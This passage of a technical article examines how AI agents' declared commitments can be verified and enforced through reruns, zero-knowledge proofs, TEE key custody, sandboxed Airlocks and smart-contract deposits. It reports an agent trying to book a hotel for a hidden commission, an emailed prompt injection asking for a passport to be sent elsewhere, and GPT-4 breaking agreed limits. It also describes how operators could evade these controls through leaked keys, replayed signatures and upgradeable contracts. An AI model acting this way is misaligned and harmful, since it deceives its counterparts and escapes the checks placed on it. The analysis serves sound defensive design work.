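For CliqueBot this takes very little compute. Its source is public, its only input is the text of B's program, and it returns the same answer every time, so B can run it on a laptop and work out what A must answer before A answers. If A's answer differs, A isn't following its declaration. If the two answers match, B has the same assurance about the answer as from a perfect attestation, whichever machine produced it. This check doesn't cover whether A then pays.

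Programs with other inputs need more preparation. If a wrapper reads the time or an account balance, A has to record those values in a form that B can check. If the wrapper uses random numbers, its operator can run it repeatedly and send the result they prefer. The program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent has this problem. The two agents can prevent this by each committing to a random number, then revealing both and deriving the program's randomness from a hash of the pair.

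Learned policies are harder because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Some of this is deliberate, since most systems choose each word at random from the model's suggested probabilities. A shared random seed, or a rule that always takes the likeliest word, removes it. But the arithmetic also varies. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result:

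```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1
```

A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect in September 2025 by giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and always taking the most likely word. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (pieces of words) and then began to diverge. With software that fixes the order of operations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

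If A's wrapper asks a model whether B's invoice is in order, an exact comparison with a rerun will sometimes accuse an honest A. If B tolerates differences, A's operator gains some freedom to choose the answer in borderline cases. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025 called Token-DiFR, in which the checker fixes the random seed and measures how far each token departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. This reliably detected a more heavily compressed version of a model within 300 tokens. But an approval of an invoice may be a single token, so a tolerance that works well for long answers gives B little help here. Deterministic software is the better solution if A can accept the delay.

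B also needs the model's weights to rerun it. If the weights are private, a third party who has them can rerun the model, but B then has to trust that party. With two independent re-executors, B needs only one of them to be honest. If they disagree, a referee can find which one is wrong by comparing hashes of their intermediate states, halving the disputed stretch until one step remains, and running only that step. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 halvings.

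### Proving the run instead of repeating it

A *zero-knowledge proof* can establish that a program with a given hash produced a given output, without revealing the program's private inputs and without anyone rerunning it. Its security is mathematical, so A's operator can make the proof on any computer, even one with an interposer.

Roughly, the prover works as follows:

1. Run the program and record the processor's state at every step.
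2. Express the rules of the processor as equations that each pair of neighbouring steps must satisfy.
3. Encode the record as polynomials and publish a hash that commits the prover to them.
4. Use the hash to derive random points, and show that the equations hold there.

The last step works because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million (2^20) and the random points come from a set of 2^128, a false record passes one such test with probability at most 2^20 / 2^128, or 2^−108. The prover can't choose convenient points, because the points depend on the hash it has already published.

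Checking a proof is fast, but producing one takes far more work than running the program. Succinct, a company that sells proving software, reported in May 2025 that it could prove 93% of a large sample of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, using about 200 graphics cards. A block takes hundreds of millions of processor steps, while CliqueBot's comparison of two short texts might take 100,000. At that rate, a single card should prove CliqueBot's answer within seconds, and most of that time would be fixed overhead.

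Language models need far more arithmetic. The zkGPT system (2025) needed up to 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the largest current models are much bigger. Neural networks also use functions that are hard to express as polynomial equations, so designers have to approximate them or look up their values in tables.

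A short wrapper is therefore much easier to prove, which is another reason to keep the learned policy out of the final decision. A proof of the wrapper alone would leave a model's verdict unmeasured.

When all inputs are public, as with CliqueBot, B can learn as much by rerunning the program as it could from a proof. Proofs are useful when A wants to hide something, such as a spending limit, or when the checker lacks the computing power to run the program. If the limit is hidden, A should publish a hash of it beforehand so that the operator can't choose a new limit for each deal.

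### Emptying a device's memory

Rerunning and proving concern a single run, and A's machine could still contain other code. A *proof of secure erasure*, which Perito and Tsudik introduced in 2010 for small embedded devices, excludes leftover code by leaving no room for it:

1. B sends the device enough random data to fill its entire writable memory.
2. The device computes a keyed hash of the data, using the last few bytes it received as the key.
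3. B computes the same hash and compares.

The device can't hash the data as they arrive and then discard them, because it receives the key last. If it keeps 20 bytes of old code, it has to discard 20 bytes of B's data, and its chance of guessing them correctly is 1 in 2^160. B has to send all the data instead of a short seed, because the device could store the seed and regenerate the data when needed. After a correct answer, B can install CliqueBot on a device that contains nothing else.

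This takes time on large machines. Over a 10-gigabit connection, filling a graphics processor's 80 GB of memory takes about a minute, and filling a server's 2 TB takes nearly half an hour. The erasure also destroys everything the machine was working on.

The device must also be unable to use another computer during the proof. A remote server could forward the data to a second computer, which would calculate the hash while the server kept its old code. B must know how much memory the device has, because the old code could otherwise remain in a part B didn't fill. Proofs of erasure therefore work better for a small signing device that B or an inspector can hold and disconnect than for a server in A's building. A proof covers only the moment it is made, since A's operator can load other code the next day unless someone guards the device.

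### Network taps and recomputation

Rival states trying to verify an agreement on AI would face a larger version of B's problem. Each would need to detect undeclared computing in a data centre whose owner it distrusts, and neither would accept the other's chips. One draft proposal combines taps on network cables with recomputation.

A passive splitter copies the light on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A simple device with fixed logic hashes the copied traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner keeps the full record. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching traffic into an evaluation system inside the data centre. The system reruns the declared work, checks that it accounts for the traffic, and sends the verifier only a verdict in an agreed format. Each side supplies its own processors, and the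 two sets cross-check each other's results. Both sides need to inspect only simple analogue parts, such as the splitters.

Undeclared work would show up as traffic that no declared work explains. If the verifier examines a random 1% of the records, it catches a single violation 1% of the time, 100 violations 63% of the time and 300 violations 95% of the time. Sampling at this rate is useful against a state that needs months of hidden computing, but much less useful against A's operator, who needs to cheat only once. In the running example, cheating gains A 2 points, so at a 1% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 200 points to deter cheating.

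The proposal is still only a design. Its target cost is less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. It also needs guards or cameras to stop the owner from running another cable around the taps, and an agreed procedure to tell a malfunction from a violation. Nondeterministic models make that harder, because recomputation can fail to match even when the owner is honest. Taps also cannot reveal a second data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so other measures would have to track the chips.

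### Proof of a run and proof that there was no other

A single piece of good evidence, whether an attestation, a rerun or a zero-knowledge proof, can establish that the declared program ran and returned this answer. The claim that nothing else decided the action covers every other program, machine and person that could have taken it, so a check can support it only within a boundary that someone enforces. That boundary is the memory of one isolated device for secure erasure, and the cables of one guarded site for network taps.

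A copy of the payment key on the operator's phone is outside all of these boundaries. To block payments from the phone, B needs an account that accepts only instructions from the declared program.

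## Giving the declared program sole control of the action

Even if A's operator faithfully runs and attests CliqueBot, they can still empty the account if they have a copy of the payment key on a phone. B is safe only if the covered action requires something that only the declared program has. *Custody* means holding such a thing, whether a key, an account or the funds themselves. If the bank moves A's money only on a signature from one key, and CliqueBot has the only copy of that key, the operator can't use the phone to move the money.

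### A key that only CliqueBot knows

Suppose A's operator creates the payment key on a laptop and then loads it into the TEE with CliqueBot. Even if CliqueBot protects its copy perfectly, B can't find out whether another copy remains on the laptop, because copying a key leaves no trace. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Liquefaction* that once a user has learned a key, nobody can ever prove that only a TEE has it.

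The declared program therefore has to generate the key itself:

```
at start-up:
    sk, pk = new random key pair
    attach hash(pk) to the attestation
for each counterpart:
    if its program = my program:
        sign the payment with sk
```

The attestation ties the public key pk to CliqueBot's measurement, and the source code shows what happens to the private key sk. B can then check with the bank or on the blockchain whether pk controls A's account.

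B should read the code that handles the key as carefully as the rule for paying. If the operator supplies the random numbers, it can compute sk, so the key is no better than an imported one. A debugging function that prints the program's memory also reveals the key.

How the program stores its key is easier to overlook. A program that keeps its key only in memory loses the key, and the money it controls, when the power fails, so developers usually save an encrypted copy. On Intel SGX, the chip can tie the encryption to the program's exact measurement or to the developer's signer identity. With the signer option, any program signed by the same developer can decrypt the key on that machine. A's operator could sign an always-defecting program, load it and use it to read out sk.

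The account needs the same scrutiny, because many banks let a customer reset a forgotten password, add a second cardholder or give an order by phone. If the operator can do any of these, they can pay without the key.

### Money that the program has already promised

CliqueBot pays anyone who submits CliqueBot's own text, and A's operator can do that too. The operator starts a second CliqueBot with an empty account, lets the two programs play each other and collects A's payment, while the second CliqueBot's return payment bounces. When B's turn comes, A's CliqueBot cooperates and signs, but A has no money left to pay B. The declared program made every decision, so its sole control of the key doesn't protect B. B also needs the program to set money aside for B's deal before it answers.

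The wallet that Austgen and colleagues built has a rule of this kind. It holds the keys to cryptocurrency accounts inside TEEs and lets several people use one key under a policy, an arrangement known as *key encumbrance*. The wallet signs a player's request to spend only if

```
already spent + requested ≤ the player's allocation
and the allocation has not expired
```

A wallet with 15 ether, Ethereum's currency, can let Alice spend 5 this week and Bob 10. Until an allocation expires, nobody else can take it back, including the person who set up the wallet. Players can pass on only what they control. If A's program allocated the payment to the deal with B in this way, the operator's second CliqueBot would have nothing to collect.

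An operator can also take money with an old, unused signature. For example, on Monday the operator gets the wallet to sign a payment to the operator and keeps the signature. On Tuesday, the wallet allocates the same money to B's deal. On Wednesday, the operator sends Monday's signature to the blockchain and takes the money. To prevent this, the wallet should refuse to reassign money while someone holds an unused signature that could spend it.

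The prototype limits the damage by using Ethereum's transaction numbers. Each transaction from an account carries the next number in a sequence, and only one transaction with a given number can take effect. The wallet signs only with the current number, and moves to the next one when someone proves that the blockchain has included the previous transaction. So at most one payment signed earlier can go through after a player's access ends. The wait for this proof averaged 49 seconds when the wallet accepted the newest block, and just over 17 minutes when it waited until Ethereum treated the block as final. B should insist on the longer wait before relying on a large payment, because Ethereum can still drop a very recent block.

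### An account that people handed to a program

Many accounts depend on a password instead of a signing key. People can know the password at first, because the service will replace it on request and stop accepting the old one. Nous Research describes how the developers of TEE_HEE used this to hand over its X account. They gave the program the login details of an email account and the X account, and the program in the TEE did the rest:

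1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, and changed the email password to one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password as well and made the email account the contact address.
3. It deleted the linked phone number, disconnected all apps and ended all open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token from X, which the agent uses to read and post.

Each step removed a way for the developers to regain access. They could have used the phone number to request a password reset. A connected app could have posted with its old token, and an open browser session would have let them in without a password.

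The program requested an attestation right after the password reset and attached the account's name. Nous Research argues that an attestation with this name can exist only once the agent has exclusive ownership. That depends on the order of the steps in the code, so a reader should confirm that the program had also removed the phone number, apps and sessions before it requested the attestation.

The developers designed the program to print the login details to a log seven days after launch so that a person can recover the account. They can also switch off the machine at any time. Austgen and colleagues built a wallet with a similar compromise. In their example policy, if the wallet's blockchain fails to answer a challenge for a week, a backup system gives the key to the person who set up the wallet. This keeps the money from being lost in a breakdown, but a counterpart can count on exclusivity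 only until the key is released.

Two companies outside the TEE could still interfere. The developers chose the email service Cock.li because a user who loses the password can't recover the account. But whoever runs its servers could presumably still read a password reset message from X. The program could avoid this risk by running its own email server inside the TEE, an option Nous Research mentions but did not take.

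Nous Research does not discuss X's power to suspend the account, delete its posts or give someone else access. In July 2020, attackers who had tricked employees of Twitter, as X was then called, used the company's internal tools to take over accounts including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's. The attestation is therefore evidence against interference by the developers, but not by X. Likewise, B would have to trust A's bank even if CliqueBot held the only password to A's account.

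The agent also has an Ethereum wallet whose key it generated inside the TEE. Nous Research notes that the agent could sign its posts with this key, and readers could ignore unsigned posts. X could still delete a signed post but not forge one.

### Keys under a program that nobody declared

Encumbrance can also work against B. People usually assume that one person or company controls each key, and Austgen and colleagues set out to show that this assumption is fragile. A user can create a key in an encumbered wallet and rent out rights to use it without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain. Someone who rents one right can't see who holds the others.

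Their main example is vote-buying in online organisations whose members vote with cryptographic keys. Normally, a voter could take a briber's money and then vote the other way. With an encumbered key, the wallet gives the briber's program the sole right to sign votes on a proposal and pays the voter in the same step, so the voter can't override the purchased vote. B similarly wants A's declared program to have sole control of A's action.

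This matters to B whenever its safety depends on someone else's key. Suppose A and B put their money in an account that needs signatures from any two of A's operator, B and a neutral referee. If the referee's key is in an encumbered wallet and A's operator has rented it, the operator can provide both signatures and take all the money. Before the theft, B would see an ordinary account with three separate signers.

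Such rentals are feasible with existing tools. Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum, issued one of its non-transferable employee tokens to an encumbered account that the researchers had chosen. The researchers could have sold access to the token, but instead released the key to a real employee.

A possible defence is a proof of *complete knowledge*, which shows that some user has the key itself and can use it without restriction. The proof stays valid permanently, for the same reason that an imported key can never become exclusive again. If the referee supplies one, B knows that no program has sole control of the referee's key. The referee could still accept a bribe and sign for A's operator, so B still has to judge whether the referee is honest.

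B wants no one outside the TEE to be able to make payments with CliqueBot's payment key. A proof of complete knowledge for that key would show that someone outside can. B therefore has to decide for each key whether a program or a person should control it.

### An agent that can act only through checked tools

CliqueBot needs to make only one kind of payment, but an agent that arranges travel has to book, send documents and pay in many combinations. It is hard to write a rule that permits every harmless combination and no others. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* letting the learned policy choose its actions but requiring it to prove that each one respects an agreement.

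The agent runs inside an *Airlock*, a sandbox with open software that both parties check by remote attestation before they sign the contract. The Airlock is the declared program, and it contains the learned policy. It also holds the money, credentials and documents that the contract entrusts to it. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract, and the Airlock runs a tool call only after checking that it comes with a correct proof.

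The paper's running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency, whose agent is to arrange a three-night trip and a visa.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Budget | At most 2,000 euros in commitments, including fees |
| Passport | The Airlock may send it only to the consulate |
| Hotels | A recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Escrow | 300 euros, separate from the budget, for the agency on completion |
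| Completion | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Otherwise | A refund of the escrow if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

A language model rates the hotels from photos and reviews. Both parties fix the model and its prompt when they sign, and the Airlock records each rating, so asking again about the same evidence gives the same answer.

In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The model then rates it 5, and gives the same rating when the agent asks again. The agent books Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. It then receives an email with an instruction to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock blocks both calls because each would have required the agent to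 prove a false statement, not because it detects greed or trickery.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock formulates the statement itself, from the contract and from what the agent can see. Each tool comes with a *model*, a description of every state that might arise while the tool runs, including errors, fees and changes from outside. Leaving aside delays, the agent must prove the following:

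```
for every state that fits what the agent can see
and satisfies the contract:
    the tool's model allows at least one outcome of this call, and
    every outcome it allows also satisfies the contract
```

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book the second night for 1,200. The model allows a state with 2,100 euros committed, which breaks the budget, so the statement is false and no proof exists. If the second night costs 600 euros, commitments can reach at most 1,500 and the proof is simple arithmetic. The outcomes include states partway through the call, so the agent can't briefly overspend and then cancel.

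The condition that at least one outcome must exist prevents the agency from collecting its 300 euros early. The model of the tool that pays the agency allows no outcome until the trip is complete, so without this condition, "every outcome satisfies the contract" would be trivially true while the visa was still pending. With the condition, the agency has to prove that the trip is complete, and then gets paid without the family's approval.

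Writing and checking a proof takes time, during which the world changes. The Airlock therefore runs its own control step between calls, and this step can close the contract before the deadline. With each request, the agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the Airlock refuses the call if more than that have passed.

The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy. The agent can use any model or theorem prover, because the guarantee depends only on the check. If it can't find a proof, it can't act, even when the action would be harmless.

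### Isolation and custody

*Isolation* covers the agent, meaning the model, the code that drives it and any process they start. Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the agent affects the system only through the calls that the Airlock runs. The usual way to ensure this is to run the agent in a container that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network connection except to the agent's model provider, if the contract allows it. Without isolation, the agent could delete emails while a tool was reading the mailbox, and the tool's model would no longer describe everything that could happen. With isolation, anything a tool does while the agent is present could also happen if the agent were absent, so each tool model needs to be justified only once for all agents, however hostile.

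Isolation doesn't restrain the travel agency's staff, who are outside the container. *Custody* deals with them and with everyone else who might reach the money. In the paper's payment module, the Airlock keeps the credentials and a register of payment instructions. It records each instruction before sending it, because the payment provider may charge the account as soon as the message arrives. The proof that this register is complete uses two assumptions:

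- Only the payment routine changes the register, and it only adds entries.
- No instruction reaches the provider except through that routine, after it has recorded the instruction.

If someone has a second card for the same account, the second assumption is false. The agent could prove every call correct while spending on that card took the total above 2,000 euros.

### What the theorems establish

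Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the contract's terms hold at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests. If the agency collects the escrow, the trip was complete when the payment began. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. They also formalized the framework in Lean 4 and published the code and proofs.

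The assumptions include sound proof checking, a correctly running Airlock, and tool models that cover everything the outside services can do. The records must also describe the world correctly, and the contract must match what the parties intend. In the paper's example, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

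Hardware is another weak point. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. The interposer attacks on TEEs count against this, since a host with an extracted attestation key could fake an entire Airlock, and the family would hand it the passport and the 300 euros. The paper also describes a host that both parties trust, which is safer. Even with a genuine attestation, the host could switch off the machine, and the refund might never arrive.

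The theorems support the design, but they don't establish that a travel agency could run its business this way. The paper contains no practical evaluation, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time, whether contracts capture what people want, and whether the system finishes enough tasks at an acceptable cost. They also consider only one agent under one contract.

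### Promises to forget

Some commitments concern information instead of money. A buyer may want to inspect a trade secret before paying for it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. The seller would agree to an inspection if the buyer could promise to forget the secret after declining. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what such promises would make possible.

They model forgetting as an imaginary pill. In game theory, a player's *information set* is a group of possible histories that the player can't tell apart when choosing an action. Taking the pill merges some of these sets, so the player has to act the same way after histories it could previously distinguish. The other players see it take the pill, and they adjust their own behaviour.

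An example they credit to Wei Dai, a computer engineer, shows that an agent can benefit from forgetting. A shop offers a customer one item a day for two days. The item is worth the same amount to the customer on both days, somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The shop doesn't know the value.

If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.30 that day, then 0.60 the next day if the customer bought and 0.30 otherwise. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.60 to them. The 40% of customers who value it above 0.60 pay 0.90 over the two days. The 30% who value it between 0.30 and 0.60 pay 0.30 on the second day. The shop earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average.

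If the shop forgets who bought, it charges 0.50 on both days. Half of all customers buy on both days, so the shop earns 0.50. Forgetting raises its income because customers no longer have a reason to hide what they would pay.

The shop gains only if customers believe that it forgets, but it could easily keep hidden copies of its records. Schlegel and Sun identify this obstacle and propose using TEEs to enforce deletion. A pricing program in a TEE could receive the customer's encrypted identity, set the price and delete the record. But the customer is no better off if the payment company sends the shop a list of names or a manager can change the price by hand. To keep the shop's promise, the program must have sole control of the price and of every record of the purchase.

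As with a payment key, it matters where the information has been. Deleting a secret achieves nothing if the buyer's staff have already read it. If the seller instead sends it encrypted to a program in the buyer's TEE, and the measured code deletes it after a refusal, the buyer has no other copy. The program's answers can also leak the secret, since 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million. Schlegel and Sun refer to *one-time programs*, which prevent repeated questioning by running once and then destroying their secrets.

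### Actions that need no exclusive resource

A promise to pay B needs only one account with enough money in it. Any other accounts A's operator has don't matter, because a second payment wouldn't hurt B. A promise not to do something is much harder to secure, because it covers every means of doing that thing. If CliqueBot has promised not to buy from a certain supplier, its operator can open a new account and buy from that supplier anyway.

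The travel contract has the same limit. It protects the family's 2,000 euros, but it doesn't control payments between a hotel and the agency. Hotel Belvedere failed because of its rating, but if a hotel rated 8 paid the agency a commission and a hotel rated 9 did not, the agent could prove that booking the hotel rated 8 respected the contract. A clause against commissions wouldn't help unless the Airlock could see the agency's other accounts.

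Speech is harder still to control, since anyone with an internet connection can send a message. Custody can protect a particular secret, as the Airlock does by never showing the agent the passport's contents, but it can't support a promise that A's operator will never criticise B or tell a competitor about a deal its staff already know about. Signing helps only with attribution. If A declares that its official statements carry CliqueBot's signature, B can tell that an unsigned statement isn't official, but people can still read it.

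Sometimes the recipient of an action can give the program sole control over it. If the supplier agrees to accept orders from A's company only when they are signed with CliqueBot's key, the operator can't bypass CliqueBot by opening a new account. For this to work, the supplier must be able to recognise orders the operator places under another name and be willing to lose those sales. This is realistic for a bank or stock exchange that already identifies its customers, but much less so for a market of anonymous sellers.

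If nobody can make the forbidden action impossible, B can still ask A to put down a deposit that A loses if B proves a breach. The deposit should be held where neither A's operator nor B can withdraw it early.

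## Placing the action or a deposit in a smart contract

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and update together. It can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. A and B could use one for the payments they have promised each other:

```
until the deadline:
    accept A's payment and B's payment
if both have arrived:
    send A's payment to B and B's payment to A
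at the deadline, if only one has arrived:
    return it
```

Neither agent can now take the other's money and keep its own, so no outcome pays one agent 5 and the other 0. The remaining outcomes pay 3 each or 1 each. Ondras's wrapper follows the same rule, but the contract also holds the money.

On Ethereum, a user sends a signed instruction to the contract, and one of the network's computers puts it in a block. The other computers run the same instruction on the same code and reject the block if they get a different result. A's operator can run altered software on its own machine, but this doesn't change anyone else's ledger. The contract's account has no private key, so only the code can move its money. The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues describe also returns its escrow at a deadline, but its host can switch it off before then, whereas no single computer can switch off a contract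 on Ethereum.

B can therefore read the code that will run, without an attestation or a trusted chip. But thousands of computers repeat every step, and users pay for each step through a fee called *gas*. A learned policy is far too large to run this way, so the contract can hold only the final rule. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains don't keep data confidential by default, so the code and its data are also public.

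A contract can make the payment itself, as above. If the covered action, such as shipping goods or turning away a supplier, happens outside the contract, the contract can only hold a deposit that A forfeits if someone proves a breach.

### When the contract makes the payment

Before paying in, B should confirm that the published code is the deployed code. Otherwise, A's operator can publish the swap contract and deploy a different one that sends both payments to A. Ethereum stores the compiled form of a contract, called *bytecode*, so B rebuilds the program from its source, as for a TEE, and compares the result with the code at the contract's address. This is much easier than for a TEE, because there is only one small program to match. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, matched all six of their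 deployed contracts to the source by hash, without using the deployer's private key.

The code can match while the settings stored alongside it are wrong. For example, B's payout address might belong to A's operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues also checked that their contracts pointed to the genuine dollar token, USDC, rather than a stand-in. B should read these values through its own copy of the ledger or several unrelated services, because a website run by A's operator could show false values.

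Next, B should look for *upgrade rights*. Many developers split a contract into a *proxy*, which holds the money, and a second contract with the rules. The proxy looks up the second contract's address and runs whatever code it finds there:

```
on any call:
    run the code at address L
on a call from the administrator:
    change L
```

The proxy's bytecode never changes, so it still matches the source after the administrator replaces the rules. If B overlooks this, A's operator can wait for B's payment and then point L to a contract that pays A. A function that lets an administrator pause payouts or make an "emergency withdrawal" has a similar effect without an upgrade. B can accept such powers if the code imposes a delay longer than the deal, or if the administrator is a third party B trusts. B also has to check every other contract that this one calls. For example, USDC is upgradeable,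 and its issuer, Circle, can freeze the balance of any address, including a contract's.

Developers have a good reason to keep upgrade rights, because without them they can't fix bugs in the contract. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, to drain ether worth about $60 million. Ethereum's community changed the ledger's rules to reverse the theft, and those who refused the change continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. So the people who run a blockchain can override a contract if enough of them agree, though they are very unlikely to do it for a payment between A and B.

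B should then ask where the contract gets its information. A contract can read the ledger, but it needs an oracle for anything else, such as whether a parcel arrived. According to Allen and colleagues, an oracle can ensure that data came from a particular source but not that the data are correct. If A's operator controls the source, the operator controls the payment, even though the contract runs exactly as published.

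A proof can sometimes replace the oracle. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes a contract for agents that pay for online tools by usage. The agent locks a deposit covering its maximum budget, then submits a zero-knowledge proof that it correctly extracted the billing figures from the tool's encrypted reply. The contract pays the bill and refunds the rest. This works because the bill is a number in a known place. Judging whether a report is well written is much harder, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests using an AI judge as the oracle for such tasks. B then has to trust whoever chooses and runs the judge.

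Finally, B should confirm that the money is locked. If the contract only has permission to collect tokens from an account later, the account's owner can spend the tokens or withdraw the permission first. B should check that the contract itself holds the money and that no other claim to it has priority, and read the conditions for withdrawing it. Otherwise, B might deliver goods when the contract is empty or when A's operator can still withdraw the money.

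### How large a deposit has to be

When the contract can't take the covered action, A's operator can still cheat, and the deposit has to make cheating unprofitable. In the running example, A gets 3 by honouring its declaration and 5 by cheating. Suppose that A puts down a deposit D and loses it with probability q after cheating. Cheating then yields 5 − qD on average, so honesty is at least as good if

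```
D ≥ 2 / q
```

| Chance q that A loses the deposit | Smallest deposit |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |

At q = 10%, A has to lock up 20 for a deal that earns it 2 more than mutual defection. Here q is the probability that, after a breach, someone notices, has evidence, submits it in time and gets the correct ruling. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, q is 41%. The next section discusses how far B can estimate q from an agent's past behaviour.

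The formula also assumes that the deposit backs only one deal. Suppose the same deposit covers ten deals, A cheats in all of them for a total gain of 20, and one proven breach forfeits the whole deposit. At q = 10% per deal, the chance that at least one breach is proven is 65%, so the deposit has to be about 31. With 100 deals and a total gain of 200, it has to be about 200. B therefore needs to know what else the deposit backs.

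Bindschaedler and colleagues built this rule into Recourse, a system that compensates people harmed by AI agents' mistakes, such as deleting too many rows from a database. The operator registers each type of action with a recovery method and a maximum payout. Recourse allows a new action only if the bond covers all open exposure plus that action's maximum payout. In simulations, a bond of ten times the maximum payout fully covered bursts of up to 8 simultaneous failures but not 16.

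The bond is sized to cover damage, not to deter cheating. The operator forfeits only the measured loss that remains after recovery, up to the maximum. If the loss is 2 and the operator gained 2 by causing it, a one-in-ten chance of paying leaves cheating very profitable, however much money is in the vault. To deter A, the contract has to take more than the damage when a breach is proven.

### False accusations

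If the forfeited deposit goes to B, a cheated B gets qD on average, which is 2 at the smallest sufficient deposit. That is more than the 1 B would get by defecting, so B could rely on A even if B expected to be cheated. But B could also make money by accusing an honest A.

Let e be the probability that an honest A loses its deposit, through error or a false accusation. An honest A then earns 3 − eD on average, so the condition becomes D ≥ 2 / (q − e). With q at 10% and e at 1%, the minimum deposit rises from 20 to about 22. An honest A must also earn at least the 1 it would get without a deal, so eD can't exceed 2. Both conditions can hold only if e is at most half of q, so when breaches are hard to detect, even a low rate of false verdicts can make honest agents refuse the deal.

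One remedy is to make accusers risk money too. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) presents a contract by Schwartzbach that does this for a sale:

1. The buyer locks the price in the contract, and the seller sends the goods.
2. The buyer accepts, which releases the price, or disputes delivery and adds a deposit.
3. The seller gives in, or adds a matching deposit and calls for an arbitrator.
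4. The party that the arbitrator believes gets back its own deposit and the price. The other loses its deposit.

Suppose the price is 100 and the arbitrator is wrong 10% of the time. A buyer who received the goods loses 100 by accepting. A buyer who disputes falsely loses the price and the deposit in 90% of cases, which costs more on average than accepting if the deposit exceeds about 11. A buyer who received nothing loses the price and the deposit in 10% of disputes, so a deposit above 900 would make accepting the loss cheaper on average. Schwartzbach sets the deposit equal to the price, which makes a false dispute cost the buyer 80 more on average than accepting, so the arbitrator never has to rule if both sides understand this.

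Recourse uses a cheaper procedure for claims that a formula can settle. The claimant posts a bond, and the claim is paid unless someone disputes it within a set period by posting another bond. If a challenger wins the claimant's bond b with probability p, loses an equal bond otherwise, and spends c on inspecting the claim, challenging pays only if

```
p > (1 + c/b) / 2
```

With c = 10, the challenger has to be 55% sure if b = 100 and 75% sure if b = 20, and nobody has a reason to check if b = 10. In the researchers' simulations, uncompensated harm was about five times the normal level when claims were inflated and no challenger appeared. When colluding challengers captured half of the disputes, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. These figures come from artificial failures with fixed rules, so they indicate where the procedure is weakest, not how often it would fail.

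### Breaches that leave no record

A contract can forfeit a deposit only on evidence it can read. Recourse ranks evidence by who can vouch for it. Records that anyone can recompute from public data, or that the infrastructure provider has signed, can trigger a payout automatically. If only the operator's software signed them, the claim goes to an arbitrator. Recourse excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation because nobody can reliably bound or measure the harm in advance.

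Who has to prove what also matters. If A has promised to pay, the contract can take the deposit unless it detects the payment by the deadline, so the burden of proof is on A and q is close to 1. This doesn't work for a promise never to buy from a certain supplier, because A can't prove that it bought nothing there. Someone else has to prove a violation by producing a receipt, and the supplier has little reason to help.

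A smart contract can verify some breaches without an oracle. If CliqueBot's key signs two contradictory statements, anyone can submit both, and the contract can check the signatures. Ethereum does this with the validators that approve its blocks, taking part of their deposit if they sign conflicting ones. B can get similar evidence by having A sign its promises in a form that any breach would contradict, but if A's operator makes a purchase under another name, B still has no evidence to submit.

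### From a research proposal to working agents

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that much research on cooperation between AI agents assumes the agents can commit themselves, and proposes blockchains as a place to test this assumption with real money at stake. Its examples come from blockchain trading, where whoever assembles a block can see other people's pending transactions and insert their own before or after them. This doesn't affect the swap contract. But if a contract asked A and B to submit "cooperate" or "defect" openly, the second to move could read the first one's choice, so both should submit a hash of their choice first and reveal the choice afterwards.

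They also doubted that penalties are enough when the rewards for cheating are occasionally enormous, and cited a loss of $20 million. The 2 in the deposit formula would then be millions, and few agents could lock up that much. Proving each computation avoids this problem, but at the time it slowed even small neural networks by a factor of 10 to 20.

Early tests with language models had no real money at stake. *FRP-38*, a project report published by Flashbots, describes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about shared resources. Binding commitments greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games but had mixed effects in the harder ones. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to limits on harvesting apples, broke them and paid the penalty, so even a fully enforceable contract can be a bad deal for an agent that doesn't understand it.

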